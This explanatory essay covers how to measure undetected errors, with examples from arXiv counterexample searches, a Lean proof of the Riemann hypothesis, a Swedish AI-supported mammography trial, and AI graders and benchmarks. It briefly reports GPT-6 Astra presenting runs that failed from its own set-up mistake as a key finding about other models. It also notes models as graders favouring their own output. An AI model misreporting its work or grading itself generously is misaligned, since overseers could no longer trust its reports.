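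| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

arXiv doesn't referee papers, so these results don't measure what referees miss. The people who had passed the theorems were, in the first instance, the authors themselves.

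Chance can't plausibly explain the rise in the share of papers without a counterexample (95% confidence interval: about 16 to 34 percentage points). The fall in major errors is less certain, because only two of the 137 newer papers had them and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they do this before posting and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. If so, the papers did improve, but the search would exaggerate the improvement if authors used a similar checker. Suppose 100 papers each contain one false theorem, and the checker can find counterexamples to 60 of them. If all the authors run the checker and correct those 60, a later search with the same checker will find nothing, although 40 false theorems remain. Its failure to find a counterexample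 is therefore no further evidence that a paper is correct.

Gehrunger's other explanation is that AI wrote part of the newer work, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September included an acknowledgment of AI use. If this explanation is right, the hit rate could have fallen even though the papers were just as faulty. The mix of subjects may also have changed, which could affect the hit rate because some fields offer more opportunities to build explicit examples.

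Major errors fell by a larger proportion than literal gaps, as we would expect if authors fixed the worst problems first. A weaker detector could also produce this pattern, because each paper appears in only one row, presumably that of its most serious problem. If the detector misses a paper's major error, the paper can drop into a milder category.

Positive controls could help separate these explanations. Researchers could alter true theorems in old and new papers to make them false, then test whether the model refutes them equally often in both groups. If it does, a fall in the model's hit rate would be a less likely reason for the change. Researchers could also repeat the search with a very different checker that few authors were using. A similar drop would strengthen the case for a real improvement.

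A search for counterexamples cannot find every error. A true theorem has no counterexamples, even if its published proof is wrong. If a theorem claims that an object with some property exists, finding one object without that property does not disprove it. And some false theorems have only counterexamples that are too large or too strange for anyone to construct. The 60.6% of papers without a counterexample may therefore include broken proofs that nobody has noticed.

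### A proof too long to read

There is a much stronger detector of errors for proofs. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

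*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that Lean's users certified a proof as correct within a day. The proof has 17 million lines. At five seconds a line, one person would need nearly twelve years of full-time work to read it, so human referees couldn't have checked it in the ordinary way.

They could do so because Lean has a kernel, a fairly small program that checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. It checks every step, however long the proof, and a persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof. He also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, someone could declare a convenient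 claim to be an axiom and derive the theorem from it.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) issued a fix for one that would have let malicious code pass off any false statement as proved. Users therefore ran several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that couldn't run any code. To pass, a false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in every checker. For two of the checkers, there is also a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

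In signal detection terms, the hit rate for invalid steps is so close to 100% that a pass all but rules them out, even though people couldn't have spotted one among 17 million lines.

The kernel can't establish whether the formal theorem correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have a real part of exactly ½. Suppose someone restricted the formal statement to zeros with a real part greater than 1. There are none, so the statement would be vacuously true and easy to prove. Every checker would accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on the real problem.

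Less extreme mismatches do occur. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns that readers need to run several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could still draw the wrong conclusion.

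The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was written before the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they wrote it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Specialists have since examined it there. The same project used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's classical theorem about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong. After Alpöge's release, two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

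Alpöge's release also covers a family of related functions, for which he had to write the formal statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros whose real part is exactly 0. If it had read "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", the statement would have been false. The kernel provides some protection against a statement that claims too much, because a false statement has no valid proof, but a statement that claims too little can still pass, so a person has to read these lines. That means reading about twenty lines, plus the definitions they rely on, instead of 17 million.

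Research groups that test AI on open problems depend on the same reading. Epoch AI uses Lean to grade solutions to 68 mathematical problems and had AI write 18 of the formal statements. It reviewed these statements but warns that they may contain errors, which could let an AI system "solve" a problem by proving something easier than intended.

Mathematicians can now check ordinary papers in Lean as well. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how those with a subscription to a leading AI model can formally verify their own results. This can catch a broken proof of a true theorem, which a counterexample search cannot, because Lean's kernel will reject the broken step. Lean is much less useful for a medical paper like those in the *BMJ* trials. It could confirm that a formula follows from its assumptions, but someone would still have to find out whether the researchers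 had assigned their patients at random.

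## A breast-screening trial that tested for no loss

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether AI could take over part of this work without missing more cancers. They counted the cancers that doctors later diagnosed in women whose screening had found nothing, because the radiologists' opinion of the new method would have been poor evidence.

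Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a program called Transpara sorted the examinations by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. The program also supported the radiologists' decisions.

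The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The ASCO Post reports that Swedish women are invited to screening every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher.

In this trial, the signal is cancer, the raters are the radiologists with or without the program, and a pass is a verdict that the woman doesn't have cancer.

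| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate H | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate F | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The cancer counts are calculated from the published rates. Radiologists with AI had a higher hit rate (p = 0.031) and the same false-alarm rate, so they did not find more cancers merely by calling back more healthy women. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

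### From "not significant" to "not much worse"

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because a trial could produce that result just by being small. Suppose this trial had included a tenth as many women and found eight interval cancers with AI and nine without. The ratio would be about the same, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 2.30, which is consistent with AI preventing two thirds of interval cancers or more than doubling them.

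A non-inferiority trial makes the researchers rule out a loss of a stated size:

1. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. Gommers and colleagues chose 20%, which means a ratio of interval cancers of 1.20. At the control group's rate, that is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.
2. After the trial, they calculate the ratio and its confidence interval. Here the ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.
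3. They compare the unfavourable end of the interval with the margin. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming no difference, so a small or careless trial tends not to reject that assumption. In a non-inferiority test, they start by assuming that the new method is worse by at least the margin, and they need enough data to reject that.

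An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions. With the same margin, the whole confidence interval would have to lie between about 0.83 and 1.20. The Swedish trial doesn't meet this standard, because AI might have prevented as many as a third of interval cancers. A hospital that only wants to avoid doing worse need not worry about that uncertainty.

| 95% interval for the ratio of interval cancers | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
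|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 to 2.30 (imaginary trial, a tenth of the size) | No | No | No |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (the Swedish trial) | No | Yes | No |
| 0.92 to 1.09 (imaginary, much larger) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.05 to 1.15 (imaginary, larger still) | Yes, AI is worse | Yes | Yes |

The two conclusions in the last row, inferiority and non-inferiority, can both be true. AI would be worse in that trial, but by less than the loss the researchers had agreed to accept. EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, gives a similar example and objects that identical results could lead to both conclusions. Such cases are a good reason to read the interval as well as the verdict.

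*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the Swedish trial, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed significance (p = 0.052), but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, which is strong evidence that detection did not decline with AI.

The trial narrowly passed its test on interval cancers. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. The trial would also have failed with a margin of 15%, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data.

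The Swedish trial's 20% margin for interval cancers can allow about the same loss as a 5% margin for sensitivity, although the two are on different scales. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a 5% margin for the sensitivity and specificity of another AI system. If 20% more interval cancers had appeared in the Swedish control group, and screening would otherwise have caught all the extra ones, the group's sensitivity would have fallen from 73.8% to about 68.6%, a loss of about five percentage points.

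### Whether a loss would have shown up

Even a narrow interval is useless if the trial would have given the same result whichever method was better. The drug regulators' guideline ICH E10, published in the United States as the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

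Suppose a company compares a new antidepressant with an established one, and patients improve equally on both. Both drugs may have worked, or the patients may have recovered without help from either. The second possibility is a realistic worry, because the guideline lists depression among the conditions where effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo. A trial without assay sensitivity can't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one, so it can make a useless drug look non-inferior.

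If one treatment does better than the other, the difference itself is evidence of assay sensitivity. If the two look alike, the guideline calls for evidence that similar past trials have regularly detected differences, and that the researchers ran the new one well enough to detect them too. It also limits the margin to the smallest benefit that the established drug reliably has over a placebo. Otherwise a new drug could lose the entire benefit and still pass.

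Earlier breast-screening studies suggest that following women for two years can reveal a difference between weaker and stronger reading. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used 24 months of follow-up to check 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first radiologist alone detected 63.7% of the cancers, while two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, detected 73.9%. False alarms were about equally common with both methods. This comparison had an advantage over the Swedish trial because it applied both kinds of reading to the same mammograms.

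By the Danish figures, going from two readers to one would raise the share of missed cancers from 26.1% to 36.3%, an increase of 39%. If all the additional misses became interval cancers, the Swedish trial's 20% margin would rule out losing more than about half of the second reader's benefit. But some missed cancers grow slowly and stay hidden until the next screening. If only half of the additional misses appeared before then, interval cancers would rise by about 20%, and the margin would allow the whole benefit to be lost. The margin is therefore less strict than it looks, although the measured ratio of 0.88 gives no sign of such a loss.

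The trial also provides some evidence of its own assay sensitivity, because it detected a difference in the hit rate. That is reassuring about how the researchers ran it, but it is weaker evidence that the trial could detect a difference in interval cancers. These are much rarer than cancers found at screening and include some that no radiologist could have seen.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) examined this last problem in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* Two experienced radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. They sorted the images into those where the cancer had been visible, those with minimal signs and those that were truly negative, which can happen when a tumour grows quickly after screening.

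Interval cancers that were invisible at screening will occur equally often in both groups, apart from chance, so they pull the ratio towards 1. The confidence interval allows a rise of up to 18% in all interval cancers. If half of the 93 in the control group were invisible at screening, that rise would mean about 36% more misses among the visible ones.

Careless work could also have made the groups look more alike, for example if some women in the AI group had received ordinary double reading by mistake. The FDA guideline warns that researchers have less incentive to prevent such errors when they hope to find no difference. It adds that other errors, such as imprecise measurements, widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show.

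### What later cancers reveal

An interval cancer counts as a failure of screening even if both radiologists were certain that the mammogram was clear, and a persuasive AI system can't change that. Evaluators who judge a model trained on their approval have no comparable check on their judgments.

But the follow-up doesn't reveal every missed cancer. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later in the AI group. In total, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in fifty trials. The most likely explanation is that dozens of women in the control group had cancers still undetected when the follow-up ended.

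In that case, 73.8% overstates the control group's hit rate. If the women in that group had as many cancers as doctors found in the AI group, the two radiologists caught only about 63% of them. The AI group's 80.5% is probably too high as well, since some of its cancers must also have gone undetected.

It is harder to tell whether finding those additional cancers helped the women. Some would have become dangerous later, so early treatment may have saved lives. Others might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the surgery or radiotherapy was unnecessary. Counting the cancers found at the next screening round would help distinguish these cases. If many of the additional cancers were early finds, the AI group should have fewer left to detect.

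Interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the control group. The counts were 38 and 48 for cancers that were large or otherwise advanced, and 43 and 59 for types other than luminal A, which tends to have the best outlook. They present these figures as descriptive rather than as statistical tests, and even the last difference, which is the largest, could be due to chance. The trial has not shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

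The hit rate was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a hit rate of 71.1% with AI and 60% without. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

All these results describe radiologists and software working together. The software determined how many radiologists read each examination and also gave them advice, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two roles. It also doesn't measure how often radiologists corrected the software's mistakes. A hospital can have good evidence that the combination works and still not know whether its radiologists would notice if an update made the software worse.

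### Blind comparisons of AI and human work

Researchers often compare AI with people by showing raters two unlabeled pieces of work and asking which is better. The judges in King and Worthington's comparison of peer reviews preferred the AI's work in the large majority of cases, as Dolan reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). Such a clear preference shows that the judges responded to some difference, though not necessarily a difference in quality. An even split is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the work is equally good or that the raters can't tell good work from bad.

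Signal detection theory shows how large a difference an even split could hide. Suppose the human's work really is better in every pair, so that choosing it is correct. Each piece gives the rater an impression of quality that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the average impressions of the two kinds of work are d′ apart. The rater chooses the piece that makes the better impression. The gap between the two impressions averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up to 2. The rater is right whenever this gap is above zero, so:

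P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct. The formula d′ = √2 × z(P) converts the proportion correct, P, back to sensitivity.

Raters who choose the better work 52% of the time have an estimated d′ of 0.07, however many pairs they judge. The number of pairs determines which other values of d′ are consistent with that result.

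| Better work chosen | 95% interval for the percentage | 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 42% to 62% | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| 520 of 1,000 | 49% to 55% | −0.04 to 0.2 |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51% to 53% | 0.04 to 0.1 |

A finding from 100 pairs that raters could not tell the difference is compatible with a modest ability to tell. With 10,000 pairs, the raters' preference for the human work is statistically significant but tiny, as in the imaginary trial where AI was both worse and non-inferior. The intervals are also calculated as if every judgement were independent. We learn less about raters in general from a thousand judgements by ten raters than from a thousand judgements by different people.

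Someone who wants to show that AI work is nearly as good as human work should therefore set a margin first, for example that raters choose the human work less than 55% of the time. If raters actually choose both equally often, about 780 independent judgements give an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls below that margin.

Even then, the interval describes only what these raters noticed, and more data would narrow it without helping them notice more. The four annotators who didn't write with AI could have judged thousands of articles and produced a very narrow interval close to zero, while frequent users identified nearly all the AI articles.

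Positive controls, here pairs of a sound piece of work and a copy with a known serious flaw, can give the comparison the assay sensitivity it lacks. Including them is like adding a placebo group to a drug trial that compares two treatments, which the FDA guideline describes as often possible and advantageous.

Researchers can also use the controls to choose a sensible margin. Suppose raters prefer the sound version in only 60% of the control pairs, a d′ of 0.36. A margin of 60% would then be worthless, because AI work as bad as the damaged copies could reach it. A margin of 55%, or a d′ of 0.18, would rule out a loss more than half as large as the planted one, at least as these raters perceive it. If they prefer the sound version in 51% of pairs, no margin would make the comparison useful, and the researchers need better raters or a different method.

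Easy tasks also hide differences between AI and human work, because both versions will be good and even excellent raters will split evenly. The guideline warns about a similar problem in drug trials whose patients tend to get better without treatment, which leaves no room for a drug to help. Expectations can hide differences too. In the guideline's example, doctors who know that every patient may be receiving an effective drug tend to read blood pressures as normal. Raters who assume that both reports come from competent authors may excuse an odd result in the same way.

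Some tests count a failure to find any difference as a success for the AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The evaluators were clearly finding faults, since they rejected more than four fifths of Fable 5's projects. As the rate rises, it will matter more whether they are also missing some. Having them compare one professional's work with another's would give a useful benchmark, because they might not accept all of the professionals' work either.

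### Two models that tied on an index

Automatic benchmarks can lack assay sensitivity too. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. When the work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

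*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains its grading method in its account of an October round with earlier models. For each task, graders used a list of things they would expect from an employee, and the score is the share of these that the AI's work achieved. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the AI. At 65%, the work would need to be rejected or revised, and the score may come mostly from the easier items on the list.

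GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A rater who saw only the finished report might have found this conclusion interesting, and would have had to check the set-up to see that it was a mistake.

An index can also produce a tie by averaging scores when each model is better at a different skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra held the record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A customer who needed only one of these skills would learn little from the combined score.

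The 17-point gap is evidence that hand grading can separate models that look equal on the index, but it only roughly measures how far apart they are. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval around an average gap of 17 points would run from about 0 to 34. The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both scored 65%.

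The order can also reverse on other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they found it weak at software engineering. Hong's result therefore applies best to work like Epoch AI's, where the graders knew what a good result looked like because they produce such work themselves. The models were less reliable judges. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people, so using them as graders could have hidden the shortcomings the test was meant to find.

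## Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The number of flaws that raters find and confirm in a batch is only a minimum. Estimating the rest requires knowing roughly what share the raters missed. Three common methods are to plant errors, to compare what two raters found, or, if raters found nothing, to calculate how many flaws they could plausibly have missed.

### Planted errors

Suppose a company plants 20 errors in a batch of reports. Its raters catch 14 of them and also find 21 real flaws. They caught 70% of the planted errors, so if they catch real flaws at the same rate, the 21 they found are 70% of the total:

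real flaws = 21 / 0.70 = 30

Nine real flaws are therefore still in the batch. Engineers call this method error seeding.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough hit rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 46% to 88%, which puts the number of real flaws between 24 and 46. If raters had caught 140 of 200 planted errors, that estimate would narrow to between 28 and 33. Neither range accounts for chance variation in the number of real flaws found, which could have been 19 or 23 instead of 21.

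The same arithmetic works for the checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on published AI papers. The checker raised 4.66 flags per paper, 83% of them correct, and it caught 60% of planted errors. The estimate is therefore 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.4 mistakes per paper, of which the checker missed about 2.6.

### Real flaws can be harder to catch

Error seeding assumes that raters catch planted and real flaws equally often. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested this on a system that answers plain-language questions by querying a database. The system uses a confidence score to decide whether to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. Withholding an answer counts here as flagging it.

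The researchers took answers labelled correct and planted eight kinds of error in them, with 60 examples of each kind. Fixed rules covered four kinds, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, and the system withheld all of those answers. An AI judge had to recognise the other four, such as a wrong time period or a partly answered question, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of those, depending on the kind. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

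If the company's raters also caught only 43.7% of real flaws, then there were about 48 in total (21 / 0.437), and the raters missed about 27 instead of nine.

The two measures differ in the kinds of mistake they cover as well as in where the errors came from. The 70% to 90% figure covers four chosen kinds, each with a check designed to catch it, while the 43.7% figure covers every wrong answer, including mistakes that no check was designed for. The system also withheld many right answers, so neither figure alone measures how well it separates wrong answers from right ones.

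| | Planted errors, four judge-checked kinds | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld (H) | 77.5% | 43.7% |
| Right answers withheld (F) | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The researchers measured the false-alarm rate for the planted errors on the same answers before altering them. The gap is wider after accounting for false alarms than in the hit rates alone, because the score barely separated the model's own wrong answers from right ones.

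Some of the gap may come from the labels. A language model judged which answers were wrong, and a later version of it reclassified 114 of those roughly 400 answers as right. But on a second set of questions, which the later version labelled, using the score still withheld 54.8% of wrong answers and 49.0% of right ones.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) found a similar gap. An AI model planted defects in 47 software design documents, some of them visible in the document itself, such as a claim of ten events beside a list of twelve. Four AI review set-ups caught between 79% and 88% of the visible defects. In 11 other documents, each with a real defect that developers had later corrected, the set-ups caught only three to five of the defects. The sample is small, but a reviewer with a true hit rate above 77% would be unlikely to catch as few as five out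 of 11.

### Two raters who work separately

In a method called capture–recapture, ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch.

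Suppose two raters check the same batch without seeing each other's notes. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second rater found half of the first rater's 20. If that rater also found half of all the flaws, the 15 are half of the total:

total flaws = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the raters have seen 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 flaws, so five remain. Chapman's formula, a version for small counts, adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 23 to 36, but the raters have already seen 25 flaws, so the plausible range is 25 to 36.

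This method requires no planted flaws, but it assumes that every reported flaw is real and that someone matches the two lists correctly. If the first rater's list also included ten false alarms, the estimate would rise to 30 × 15 / 10 = 45. If the raters described two of the shared flaws so differently that they looked like separate ones, the overlap would be 8 and the estimate 37.5.

The most troublesome assumption is that each rater is no more likely to find a flaw the other found than one the other missed. A batch might contain 20 easy flaws, which each rater catches 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. If the raters work separately, each finds an average of 18 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, or 26 in all. Their findings overlap on about 16 easy flaws and one hard one. The estimate is then 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, although the batch contains 100.

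The estimate is too low because the easy flaws inflate the overlap. In general, if N is the true number, a and b are the raters' average hit rates, and cov is the covariance between their chances of catching each flaw, the estimate comes out near:

N × ab / (ab + cov)

When the same flaws are easy for both raters to find, cov is positive and the estimate is too low. If one rater concentrates on arithmetic and the other on wording, cov is negative and the estimate is too high.

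Farrag's data allow a check against a known total. The AI model had planted equal numbers of three kinds of defect: visible errors, decisions missing from the document, and requirements that contradicted an earlier conversation between the developer and an AI assistant. One set of detected defects came from three pooled reviews by Anthropic's Opus model, and another from a five-stage review tool made by Google, which also ran on Opus. Neither had access to the conversation.

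| Kind of defect | Pooled reviews | Review tool | Both | Seen by either | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing decision | 98 | 76 | 67 | 107 | 111 | 141 |
| Visible in the document | 131 | 112 | 112 | 131 | 131 | 141 |
| Contradicts the conversation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | None possible | 141 |
| All | 230 | 190 | 179 | 241 | 244 | 423 |

Capture–recapture would have estimated that three defects remained, when there were 182. Most of the 182 were contradictions that a reader of the document had almost no way to notice. But the estimate also missed most of the remaining defects of the other two kinds.

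The estimate can fail in the same way with real flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 265 historical code changes, each with a known security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and its older GPT-5.6 sol found 148, including 144 of the same ones. Those counts give an estimate of 208 flaws in total. The two models together had found 206, so the estimate would suggest that two flaws remained, when 59 did.

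Two raters make a better pair if they miss flaws for different reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture–recapture to an AI agent's actions, using several incomplete logs in place of raters. In the main experiment, the systems that delivered two of the logs had an outage at the same moment. The 95% interval calculated from those two logs alone contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, but the interval was typically less than four actions wide, and nothing in the result indicated the error.

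Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, the state in which the agent left the system. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300. For AI outputs, a comparable pair of checks might be a person reading a program and software running it on unusual inputs.

### When raters find nothing

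A batch in which raters find no flaws gives the first two methods nothing to scale up, but it still sets a limit if H is known. Suppose flaws occur at random, with an average of λ per batch, and raters catch each one with probability H. They will then find λH flaws per batch on average, and the chance that they find none is e^(−λH). That chance falls to 5% when λH is about 3. A larger λ would make a clean result unlikely, so the 95% upper bound on the expected number of flaws is:

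λ ≤ 3 / H

| Hit rate H | Upper bound on expected flaws |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 4.3 |
| 43.7% | 6.9 |
| 13.6% | 22 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. If raters who catch flaws at that low rate find none in a batch, the process that produced it could still average 22 flaws per batch.

The bound describes the process rather than the particular batch. If a batch contains M flaws and the hit rate is H, raters miss them all with probability (1 − H)^M. At a hit rate of 13.6%, raters would miss all of 20 flaws about 5% of the time. At 70%, they would miss both of two flaws 9% of the time and all of three flaws 3% of the time.

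The hit rate is uncertain, so using the lower end of its range is safer. For 14 catches out of 20, that is 46%, which raises the bound from 4.3 flaws to 6.6. Flaws that come in groups weaken the bound further. If a misread instruction produces ten flaws at once, and raters notice either all ten or none, the formula limits the number of groups rather than the number of flaws. At a 70% hit rate, the bound would be 4.3 groups, or 43 flaws.

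Venkat and Anjali's comparison also applies here, because a bound based on planted errors is too low if real flaws are harder to catch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests measuring a judge's error rates on outputs that people have labelled, which can include real flaws.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) refused to use this kind of bound for a result that looked perfect. An AI code reviewer made 178 claims, and a scoring system found none of them false. If the scorer caught every false claim, the formula would put the error rate below 3/178, or 1.7%. But the claims weren't independent, because they came from repeated runs on only eight pieces of code, and the scoring was incomplete. Kwon did test the scorer with 12 fabricated claims as positive controls, and it rejected all of them. That result is still compatible with a scorer that catches only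 75% of false claims, which would raise the bound to 2.2% even if the claims had been independent.

### Flaws that several checkers miss

Adding more checkers helps only as far as they miss different flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

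share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim 0.5% of the time. That share could be as high as 5%, ten times as much, if every claim that fools the better checker also fools the other. We therefore can't estimate it precisely from the two miss rates alone.

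Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap for 15 language models judging the same claims. They trained small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and compared the verdicts in pairs. The two classifiers in a pair disagreed on only about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors. At that rate, the checkers in the example would both miss 3% of false claims, six times as many as independent checkers would. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

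A test can prove that two checkers share some errors, even when nobody knows the right answers. An evaluator asks both checkers whether 61 is larger than 72, and separately whether it is smaller. If both say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. If both checkers accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and also accept the true one in six of those, the test reveals six shared errors. In the other four pairs, they accept the false statement and reject the true one, which the test cannot distinguish from agreement on the right answer.

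The test therefore sets a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum. Gorbett and colleagues warn that methods that estimate accuracy from agreement alone count shared errors as correct answers.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. A standard formula turns the average correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors into a number of effectively independent votes:

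9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

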